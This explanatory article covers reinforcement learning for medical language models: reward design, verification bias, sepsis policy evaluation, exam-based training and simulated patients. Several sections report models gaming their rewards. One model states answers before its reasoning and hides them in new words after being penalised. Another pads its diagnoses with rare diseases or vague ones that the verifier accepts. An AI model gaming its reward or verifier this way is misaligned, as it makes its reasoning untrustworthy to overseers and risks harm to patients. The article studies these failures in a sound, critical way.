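# Reinforcement learning for medical language models: rewards without ground truth, and claims of superhuman diagnosis

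## Reinforcement learning, and what counts as a correct answer in medicine

Medical language models are AI systems that answer health questions in ordinary text, suggest diagnoses or advise on treatment. Developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a scoring procedure gives each of the model's answers a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. RL has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer. Medicine has far fewer such checks. A doctor who starts a patient on one drug rarely learns whether another would have worked better, and two competent doctors may well choose differently. Anyone who trains a medical model by RL, or claims that a model diagnoses better than physicians, therefore has to choose a stand-in for the correct answer.

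Claims of superhuman diagnosis cover different kinds of systems. Baichuan-M3, from the Chinese company Baichuan, and ResidencyRL, which uses simulated patients, both involve training on clinical rewards. OpenAI's o1-preview is a general reasoning model trained with RL on other tasks, which researchers later tested on medical cases. Microsoft's MAI-DxO organises existing models into a diagnostic procedure without retraining them. A high score for MAI-DxO or o1-preview is therefore little evidence that clinical rewards work.

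### From prompt to update

Training starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A reward function scores the answers. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and moves on to the next prompt.

The main alternative to RL is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate existing answers. RL needs only a way to score answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its R1 model, argues that imitation can limit a model because people tend to leave out their checking and second thoughts when they write.

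DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If answer *i* gets reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage *A*ᵢ is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58 each, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group whose answers all score the same contributes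 nothing to learning, even if they are all wrong.

The full method also discourages large changes to the model in two ways. It caps how much the training objective can improve from changing an answer's probability in a single update, and it adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first report on the same model, describes training a precursor called R1-Zero, which generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. Over the run, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This stage of training included no worked solutions.

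### Rewards that a program can check

That result depended on verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer against a known correct result. For a mathematics problem, R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a simple rule compared it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a computer ran the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek added a second reward, with the same weight, for keeping to a set layout, and put no other constraints on the reasoning.

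DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score the reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such scorers, meaning that a model raises its reward without getting better at what the designers wanted to measure. When it later trained R1 itself on general conversation, where no rule could decide which reply was better, it did use learned scorers. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

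If a medical model were rewarded for the number of dangerous conditions its answer mentions, it could raise its score by warning every patient with a headache about meningitis, stroke and brain tumours, even though this would make its advice worse.

### Diagnoses with a definitive test

Some clinical answers are much easier to check than others. The easiest is a final diagnosis for which medicine has a reference standard, a test or procedure that doctors accept as settling whether the patient has the disease, such as a biopsy for prostate cancer. Checking such a diagnosis is similar to checking the answer to a math problem, because a program can compare the model's diagnosis with the label in the patient's record.

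Reference standards are often invasive, so doctors reserve them for patients who already look ill. Labels therefore come mainly from those patients, and the resulting distortion is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result exceeds some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, which leaves little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

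A small example shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. A screening test correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. Doctors then biopsy everyone the test flagged, but only one in ten of the rest.

| | All patients: diseased | All patients: healthy | Biopsied: diseased | Biopsied: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
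| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |

The test's true sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, is 80%. Its true specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is 90%. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, and a specificity of 81/171, or 47%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* also reports that studies that drop unverified patients overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity.

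About a third of the 253 biopsied patients have the disease, compared with a tenth of the whole group, so a model trained with RL on only the biopsied patients will probably learn to suspect the disease too readily. If the dataset's builders instead record everyone without a biopsy as healthy, 18 sick people will be mislabelled, and the reward will penalise the model for diagnosing them correctly.

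Verification bias has often affected real studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a well-known study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an older review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

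A diagnosis in a hospital record is also less reliable than it looks if no reference test has confirmed it. *Concordance between clinical diagnoses and autopsies anatomopathological findings* compared doctors' diagnoses with autopsy results at one university hospital. For circulatory disease the two agreed in 82% of cases, but mostly because both found no such disease; agreement on its presence was only 35%. The study's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. Autopsies are done after only some deaths, so these figures may not hold for patients in general, but they are a reason not to treat the discharge diagnosis as the correct answer.

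### Diagnoses that rest on agreement

Some conditions, most obviously psychiatric ones, have no biopsy or scan that could settle the diagnosis, so the nearest thing to a correct answer is what experts agree on. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, two doctors who read the same written case gave the same diagnosis 54.9% of the time, so an answer key written by one would have marked the other wrong in nearly half of cases. Chance alone would have produced 13.1% agreement, which puts reliability at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Psychiatrists did little better than residents (0.50 against 0.45), and years of experience made no significant difference.

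*Inter-rater reliability of needle EMG pattern classification among physicians* found better agreement, though it was still far from complete. Nineteen physicians classified 30 recordings of muscle activity as normal, muscle disease or nerve disease. They agreed 73% of the time, against 35% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.58. When each physician was compared with a consensus standard, the kappas ranged from 0.29 to 0.90. A panel's verdict is probably a better label than one doctor's, since it averages out personal quirks, but scoring against it still measures conformity with the panel. The same limit applies to HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, because physicians wrote its scoring criteria.

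### Choosing a treatment

With treatment, experts may fail to identify the right answer, and there may also be more than one. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured this in sepsis, a condition in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors have to decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six written cases, each with 14 to 16 possible plans. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every plan on a seven-point scale.

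Without AI advice, the physicians as a group chose an average of 7.7 different plans per case. They picked one of the panel's top-rated plans 47.1% of the time. The panel rated between one and four plans as best for each patient and at least three as somewhat likely to help. The cases were chosen to be hard, so the spread in everyday practice is presumably smaller. But a model's advice would be most useful on hard cases, and a reward that accepts only one plan would push the model away from others that the experts thought just as good. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) therefore treat verifiability as a matter of degree in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*.

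Instead of relying on experts, training could reward the model when the patient gets better. A death or a recovery is easy to record, and it is what everybody cares about. But it may come weeks after the decision, with many other decisions in between. It is also a noisy measure of the quality of care, since very ill patients sometimes die under excellent care and others survive poor care.

The deeper obstacle is that nobody can observe what a different treatment would have done. A model can try 16 answers to a mathematics problem and find out which were right, but a patient gets only one course of treatment. As *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out, hospital records show what clinicians chose, not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A randomised trial can estimate the average difference between two treatments,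 but not what the other treatment would have done for a particular patient.

### History: the AI Clinician of 2018

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from outcomes predates today's medical language models. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) applied RL to the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions. The system, called the AI Clinician, sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. It received a reward if the patient survived to 90 days and a penalty if the patient died. On records from other hospitals, the team estimated the value of the system's choices at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' choices. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system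 would have recommended. The evaluation used only past records, so no patient received treatment on the system's advice.

Importance sampling is the usual method for estimating how well a new treatment policy would have worked. It gives weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends, and little or none to everyone else. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how quickly the number of usable patients falls as decisions accumulate. Several of the AI Clinician's creators co-wrote the paper, which used a sepsis policy trained on the same hospital database. An average stay involved 13 decisions. If doctor and policy agreed on each one with a probability of 70%, independently, all 13 would match for only about one patient in a hundred. In the test data, only 25 of 3,855 patients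 carried any weight, and their stays were much shorter than average.

One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anybody highest, because the patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors were the least ill to begin with. The learned policy itself tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option with almost no record of failure. Gottesman and colleagues also examined the argument that mortality is lowest where doctors' doses match the policy's. They drew the same plot for policies of random doses and of no treatment, and those plots looked equally impressive.

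Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered other critics who had raised related objections. The team had restricted the system to doses that doctors gave fairly often, and it recommended more vasopressor than doctors used, which is hard to reconcile with a bias towards doing nothing. They also defended survival as the reward, citing evidence that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure can worsen long-term survival. These are reasonable replies, but they also described the system as nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. Its advice would change treatment only where it disagrees with doctors, and they accepted that one can infer little in those cases.

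Later work has the same problem. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, which concerns a sedative, reports effective samples of 3 patients out of 2,531 in one group and 8 out of 274 in another. Sivaraman and colleagues tested a different sepsis system, which recommends the treatment that had the lowest death rate among similar past patients. Its choices scored higher than the doctors' overall under importance sampling, but lower in three of the four groups of complex cases the researchers defined, though those three differences were not statistically significant. On the written cases, always following the system's single recommendation would have produced a top-rated plan 31.8% of the time, far less often than the physicians did unaided. The researchers call both the retrospective estimates and the panel's ratings imperfect proxies for survival.

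### Scoring the steps, and models as judges

When a reward arrives only at the end, the algorithm has to work out which earlier decisions contributed to it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. In the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used, a patient's history could contain up to 20 decision points but only one outcome. A similar problem arises within a single long answer from a language model. GRPO as described above gives every word of an answer the same advantage, including the words in a mistake the model later corrected.

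An outcome reward scores only the final result, while a process reward also scores the steps. Process rewards are appealing in medicine because an outcome reward gives the same score to a careful prescription and a lucky one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a medication decision whose correctness may depend on whether somebody first checked the patient's kidney function and allergies.

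However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model trained with process rewards can learn to produce steps that look correct to the scorer but aren't. For example, a medical model might learn to ask about allergies in every conversation and then ignore the reply.

RL also needs far more scores than doctors have time to give, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. DeepSeek used one to compare pairs of replies when it built its scorer for general conversation, and its precautions illustrate what can go wrong. DeepSeek instructed the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two replies. It ran each comparison four times and shuffled which reply came first, because judges can favour a reply for its position. It discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, and it kept the preferred and rejected replies at similar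 lengths overall so that the scorer would not simply learn to favour long ones.

GRPO amplifies small errors of this sort. Suppose a judge scores four equally good medical answers 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, giving the two longer ones the higher score. The mean is 0.805 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1, as if two of the answers had been right and two wrong. If that happens across thousands of prompts, the model will learn to write longer answers.

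## Exam answers as rewards: HuatuoGPT-o1 and AlphaMed

Medical exams provide a large stock of questions with official answers, which hospital records mostly lack. Exam questions therefore became the first source of verifiable rewards for medical language models. Most of this work uses MedQA and MedMCQA. MedQA has 10,178 training questions and 1,273 test questions from the United States licensing exam, and MedMCQA has more than 180,000 training questions from Indian entrance exams. MedXpertQA, a harder set, serves mainly as a test.

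### HuatuoGPT-o1: exam questions without the options

The early landmark, *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024), appeared in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek published R1. The team started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions. It removed short questions, questions with several correct answers, and those that three small models all got right, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove any that looked ambiguous. Because models can guess multiple-choice answers too easily, GPT-4o then rewrote the remaining questions as open ones, without answer options. One of the resulting 40,000 questions describes a 51-year-old man with an enlarged heart and an irregular rhythm and asks for the most likely cause. The reference answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a persistently fast heart rhythm.

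Diseases often have several names, so a program can't simply search the model's text for the reference answer. GPT-4o served as the verifier, comparing each answer with the reference and returning true or false. The researchers checked 200 of its verdicts by hand. It was right 96.5% of the time in the first stage of training and 94.5% in the second, compared with 70.5% and 74.5% for a text-matching rule. The second stage was RL, so roughly one in 18 of the rewards was probably wrong.

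In the first stage, the model learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning. GPT-4o attempted a question, and whenever the verifier rejected its answer, it tried again with a randomly chosen strategy, such as returning to an earlier step or checking its own conclusion. Once it reached the right answer, it rewrote the whole search, including the failed attempts, as one continuous train of thought. The team fine-tuned its model on about 20,000 of these rewritten searches. The second stage was RL on the remaining questions using PPO, which is older than GRPO and trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0.1, and a response with no answer 0.

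Training started from two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model's average score on the medical tests rose from 55.4% to 59.8% after imitation and to 63.9% after RL. The larger model's average rose from 70.3% to 71.0% and then to 73.4%. RL therefore accounts for about half of the gain in the small model and most of it in the large one. Fine-tuning the small model on the exam answers alone, with no reasoning, raised its MedQA score only from 58.7% to 60.0%.

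### AlphaMed: rewarding the right letter

AlphaMed uses neither the worked reasoning nor the verifier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Distillation*, 2025) kept the multiple-choice options and gave a reward of 1 if the response ended with the right letter in a box, and 0 otherwise. They trained the same Llama models with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each question. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 questions, or about one pass through a set of 19,178 questions that included all of MedQA's training questions and about 9,000 from MedMCQA.

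The table shows the percentage scores that Liu and colleagues reported. The last row, included for comparison, comes from *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 13.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 72.6 | 16.8 |
| AlphaMed 8B | 76.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4 | 21.3 |
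| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 83.3 | 26.4 |
| AlphaMed 70B | 87.5 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3 | 37.8 |

The simpler method did better, even though its training included no examples of reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that the model still wrote step-by-step explanations.

What the model learned is less clear. Liu and colleagues graded each question by how often the 8B model got it right in five attempts before RL. They then trained a model on only 2,400 easy questions, which the 8B model had answered correctly at least four times out of five. The trained model matched or beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on several tests. RL on such questions can hardly have taught it much new medicine, and more likely made it use what it knew more reliably. Liu and colleagues also concluded that if a model can score highly on these tests without ever training on hard questions, the score may not reflect genuine reasoning.

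The choice of questions still mattered. Training only on the hardest ones gave the best results on MedXpertQA but worse results on other benchmarks. Adding yes/no questions generated by a program from research abstracts lowered the average score. Models trained on those questions alone stopped improving after about 20 steps, because more groups of answers were entirely correct or entirely incorrect, which left GRPO nothing to learn from.

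The size of these gains also depends on how researchers test the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B scores 58.7% on MedQA in the HuatuoGPT-o1 paper and 61.6% in *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 70.9% for Llama and 72.2% for HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, which makes the gain 1.3 points instead of 14. The most likely explanation is that the teams prompted the model differently. If so, a good prompt can produce much of the improvement that training did.

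DeepSeek-R1, a general model, outscores both HuatuoGPT-o1 and AlphaMed, though it is far larger. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four general 2025 models on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Their scores ranged from 95.6% for Grok-4 to 97.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no significant differences, so written exams no longer distinguish the leading models. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) write in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models do well on specialists' multiple-choice exams but still do worse on complex medical reasoning.

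### What the answer key leaves unchecked

One MedQA question describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has had burning on urination for a day. It gives her temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and mentions that she has no tenderness over the kidneys. The right treatment is nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic. In a clinic, the same patient might say only that it burns when she urinates. The doctor would have to find out that she is pregnant, which limits the choice of drug, and check for signs that the infection has reached her kidneys. Because exam questions supply this information, a model can earn the full reward on thousands of them without asking anything. Later methods address this gap by rewarding decisions over several turns.

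Exam questions also have one right answer by design, and Chen, Cai and colleagues removed those that seemed not to. That filter would have removed the sepsis cases in which physicians chose an average of 7.7 different plans.

A right answer does not guarantee good reasoning. Mu and colleagues sampled 2,000 correctly answered questions from each of several models and had three large language models score the explanations. AlphaMed 8B got 0.98 for logical coherence, while the researchers' own model averaged 8.64 across all criteria. AlphaMed's exam scores were among the best, so the low score is striking, but it comes from a competing team. Format may also be part of the problem, since AlphaMed was trained with rewards only for a boxed answer letter and produced no valid answers on an open-ended test in the same study.

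*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models reason or match patterns. It replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers". A model that reasons from the patient's findings should reject the remaining options and pick the new one, but a model that links the case to a familiar answer no longer has that answer to choose. Accuracy fell both for models trained to reason and for standard models.

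The result is a reason not to take exam scores at face value, but it doesn't prove that the models only match patterns. Ruling out every alternative is harder than recognising one good answer, probably for people as well as models. Some versions of MedQA also include "none of the above" as an option, and it is a wrong answer to the question about the pregnant woman. If it is usually wrong, models may have learned to avoid it.

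### Answers that come before the reasoning

Training on multiple-choice questions has also produced reward hacking. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on MedQA and told it to write its reasoning in a marked section, then answer with a letter. A response in the wrong format scored −1, a wrong answer 0 and a right answer 1. The trained model did about as well on MedQA as one fine-tuned on the answers, and about 8 points better on health questions from a different test.

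The researchers tracked how the model's responses changed. At first it ignored the required format, then it followed the format at great length, and later more concisely. It then began opening the reasoning section with statements such as "The correct answer is C" and justifying the choice afterwards, in far fewer words. Later it put its reasoning before that section, leaving only the answer inside. By the end, most of the reasoning was back inside the section, but some responses still revealed the answer early.

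When the researchers penalised early answers, the model revealed them just as early in other words. They saw similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters. They attribute this to the short list of options, which makes a quick guess correct often enough for RL to reinforce it. The reward also never depended on the content of the reasoning, so the model could drop the reasoning without lowering its reward.

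Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, proposed subtracting penalties for both tricks:

*R* = 1.0 × *R*(answer) − 0.5 × *P*(early answer) − 0.3 × *P*(structure)

A program computes the first penalty by turning the reasoning into a vector and measuring its similarity to a list of phrases like "the correct answer is". If the similarity passes a threshold, it becomes the penalty. A correct response with a similarity of 0.8 would score 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, less than a correct response with proper reasoning but more than a wrong one. The second penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

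The results were mixed. With the penalties, 5% of Qwen2.5-3B's MedQA responses broke the rules, compared with 23% after similar training without them. For a Llama model of the same size, the penalties lowered the share from 11% to 6%, but it was 3% before any training. On health questions from another test, the penalties left Llama with more violations (36% against 32%) and lower accuracy (15% against 20%). The experiments were small, with 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions from each source. The researchers counted violations with the same phrase matching and word count they used for the penalties, so they would have missed answers that a model had learned to leak in new words.

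Open questions, as in HuatuoGPT-o1, remove the short list of options, but the model can exploit the verifier that checks its answers. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, rewarded a model for including the correct diagnosis in a ranked list. The model began adding rare diseases to every case, because one was occasionally right. It also learned to offer diagnoses so vague that the verifier accepted them as matches for many diseases. The team then penalized diagnoses that contradicted the facts of the case, such as a disease the patient's sex rules out. To catch vagueness, it compared each diagnosis with the plausible but wrong alternatives listed in the original case report, since a diagnosis that also matches most of those is too broad to be useful.

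### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Process rewards could in principle close this gap, but they require some way to recognise good reasoning. Three recent methods differ mainly in what they use to recognise it.

Clinical-objective relative policy optimization (CRPO) rewards the form of a response as well as the correct answer. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 10 points for the right letter and 1 point for separating intuitive from analytical reasoning and putting the conclusion in its own section. A response earned another 0.5 points if its conclusion referred back to the analysis, and up to 0.5 for staying on topic in one language. When all the answers to a question are right, only these small bonuses determine which ones the update reinforces.

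Starting from Qwen2.5-3B and some worked reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, CRPO scored 53.1% on MedQA, compared with 51.1% for ordinary GRPO, and 58.1% on MedMCQA, compared with 48.9%. Language models judged the reasoning by counting things such as accurate medical claims and references to the patient's findings, which may favour longer answers. They also counted unsupported claims. Without DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, ordinary GRPO raised these from 0.69 to 1.21 per MedQA answer, and CRPO raised them to 1.06. Rewarding correct answers thus made the explanations less reliable, and the format bonuses only partly offset this. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that people need to check their findings.

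Language models may be unreliable judges of reasoning. When Bin Tarek and Beheshti had two models score the same 50 responses, the scores for reasoning quality correlated at only about 0.06. One judge was a small model, so stronger pairs may agree better.

MedCEG compares the content of the model's reasoning with a reference. Mu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain the answers to difficult questions and kept an explanation only if its final answer was right. Three other models broke each explanation down into links between findings and conclusions, and the team kept the links that at least two of them had extracted. The team then traced back from the correct answer and removed shortcuts, which left a "critical evidence graph", a map of the steps needed to reach that answer. During RL, the model received credit for mentioning the graph's concepts, reproducing its links, and reproducing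 links that join into a single chain. If the graph has five links and the model reproduces four, three of them connected, it scores 0.8 for links and 0.6 for the chain. The model received separate rewards for right answers and correct format.

The method's clearest success was on MedCase, a test of open-ended diagnosis, where it scored 31.6% against 18.4% for HuatuoGPT-o1. But the model had already reached 28.7% by imitating explanations, before any RL. The reference reasoning is also weak because the first explanation was accepted for its correct final answer, the criterion MedCEG was meant to improve on. Mu and colleagues warn that a flawed graph would reinforce wrong reasoning. They also asked human experts to score 500 responses, and 73.6% of the automated scores came within half a point of the experts'. This agreement supports the automated scores but doesn't validate the graphs used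 in training.

Med-TIV trains a separate verifier without changing the answering model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the verifier a question and a worked solution, and let it search medical textbooks and research abstracts before deciding whether the solution contained an error. It earned a reward when its verdict matched a label that the researchers describe as human-annotated. They then had Qwen2.5-7B write 32 solutions to each exam question, discarded those the verifier rejected, and took a majority vote among the rest. This raised the MedQA score from 61.0% to 75.3%, compared with 66.4% for a majority vote without the verifier.

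Searching the medical literature to check solutions contributed little, though it seems a firmer basis than a model's opinion. In a separate comparison on MedQA, the score was 69.6% with a verifier trained without searches and 70.5% when searches were added. The benefit over plain voting also fell to 0.7 points when a larger model wrote the solutions. The main measure of success was again the exam score, which can rise even if the verifier often approves bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

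### Why these rewards favour guessing

A doctor who doesn't know what is wrong can say so, order a test or refer the patient. Under AlphaMed's reward, a model that admits it doesn't know gets 0, the same as for a wrong answer. If its best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* on average, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. HuatuoGPT-o1's reward goes further, because even a certain mistake earns 0.1 and a response without an answer earns nothing. A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation:

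| Chance of being right | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 if right, 0.1 if wrong | 1 if right, −1 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| No answer given | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and declining to answer scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 puts it at 75%. In medicine the right penalty would depend on the case, since a missed heart attack does more harm than a misdiagnosed rash.

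GRPO strengthens the incentive to guess. Suppose that one of eight answers is a lucky guess, six are wrong and one is an honest "I don't know". Under AlphaMed's reward, the lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.65. The "I don't know" gets about −0.38, the same as the wrong answers, so the update makes that response less likely.

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model sometimes declines to answer. When every response is either right or wrong, changing the score for a wrong answer from 0 to −1 doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who used PPO, tried penalising wrong answers, but accuracy fell slightly and the model more often revealed the answer early.

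## Rewarding only the final decision: an experiment with simulated cases

Exam questions supply every finding the model needs, so training on them can't teach it to ask for missing ones. The obvious alternative is to let the model ask questions and reward it for its final decision. With real patients, though, nobody could be sure that the decision was the best one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz avoided this problem by simulating patients. They wrote the rules that generate each case, so they always knew the correct answer and could rule out missing ground truth as the cause if training still went wrong.

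### The simulated patients

The experiment has three tasks. In medication refills, the model decides whether to renew, change or refuse a prescription for a blood pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller, or to escalate the case. In acute diagnosis, it chooses how to respond to an adult with chest or abdominal pain, with options ranging from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. In dose adjustment, it chooses one of three intensities of blood-thinning treatment, weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding.

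Each patient has a hidden state. In the first two tasks it is a severity level (none, moderate or high), and in dose adjustment it is a combination of clot risk and bleeding risk. The model starts with little more than the complaint. On each turn it either asks about one finding, such as low blood pressure, or commits to an action, which ends the conversation. The simulator answers only that the finding is present or absent. The reward is

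*R* = *U*(state, action) − 0.03 × number of questions

where *U* is a value that Murphy and Saenz assigned to each action in each state. An action worth 0.90 that the model reaches after three questions scores 0.81.

The researchers knew every probability in the simulator, so they could also calculate the best possible policy, the rule for asking and acting that earns the highest expected reward. This policy takes into account how much each possible answer would improve the decision, and it stops when no remaining question would help enough to outweigh the penalty for asking it. In acute diagnosis, it asks 3.9 questions on average.

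They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google that Yang, Sellergren and colleagues (2025) describe in *MedGemma Technical Report*. Training used GRPO with eight attempts at each case, 300 generated cases per task and 60 updates. The main tests used 60 new cases per task, with 12 conversations for each.

### Three ways to reward the same conversation

Outcome-only training used the formula above, which leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved.

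A second version added credit for reducing uncertainty about the hidden state:

*R*(training) = *R* + *λ* × (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end)

Entropy, the measure of uncertainty, is zero when one state is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If the probability of an emergency is 50%, the entropy is 0.69. A question whose answer raises the probability to 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33, a drop of 0.37. With *λ* at 0.2, the setting for acute diagnosis, that question adds 0.07 to the reward, more than twice the penalty for asking it. GRPO applies the total reward to the whole conversation, so the model still isn't trained on which question helped.

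The last version separated exploration and commitment into two phases, each with its own updates. In the exploration phase, the model could only ask questions, and it earned its reward for questions whose answers made the hidden state recoverable. In the commitment phase, it could only choose an action, using the findings it had gathered.

Murphy and Saenz tested all the models with the original formula, so a model could not score well just by collecting the extra credit.

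### Better on average, worse in emergencies

The table shows the results for acute diagnosis. A case counts as matched if at least one of the 12 conversations earned a reward within 0.03 of the best policy's reward.

| Training | Average reward | Questions | Reward on high-risk cases | High-risk cases matched | Moderate cases matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 0.160 | 1 of 2 | 26% |
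| Outcome only | 0.285 | 1.8 | 0.098 | 1 of 2 in two runs, 0 in one | 38% |
| Uncertainty credit | 0.313 | 2.1 | 0.157 | 1 of 2 in all three runs | 67% |
| Separate phases, step 40 | 0.329 | 4.4 | 0.248 | 2 of 2 | 63% |
| Separate phases, step 60 | 0.304 | 5.0 | 0.158 | 1 of 2 | 74% |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk cases. The test set had only two high-risk cases, and the difference in matched cases was one patient in one training run. The 35 moderate cases are better evidence. Averaged over three runs each, training with uncertainty credit matched 67% of them, compared with 38% for outcome-only training. Uncertainty credit also earned a higher average reward, but that lead is less certain because the runs overlap.

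Separating the phases looked best at step 40, but Murphy and Saenz chose that checkpoint using the test cases. By step 60 the advantage on high-risk patients had disappeared, though the model still asked the extra questions. At step 40 the share of low-risk cases matched had fallen from 48% to 4%, because the model kept investigating patients more than they needed.

For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the best policy gathers four findings and then starts emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. In six of its 12 conversations, a model given outcome-only training asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17. This is premature closure, which means settling a case before gathering the information to justify the decision. A model trained with uncertainty credit started emergency treatment after four questions, and one trained with separate phases did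 so after eight. Murphy and Saenz chose these conversations as illustrations, and the uncertainty-credit example makes that training look better than it was on average, since models trained that way asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions per high-risk case.

### Why the average hides the emergencies

Emergencies had little effect on the average reward. Outcome-only training saved about 0.7 questions per patient, worth 0.02, which is more than half of the 0.034 gain in average reward. The lower scores on high-risk cases reduced the average by only 0.002, because only two of the 60 cases were high-risk. In the abdominal case, before any penalty for questions, emergency treatment was worth 0.95 and admission 0.20. At those values, admitting every emergency patient instead of giving them emergency treatment would lower the average by 0.025, less than asking every patient one more question would.

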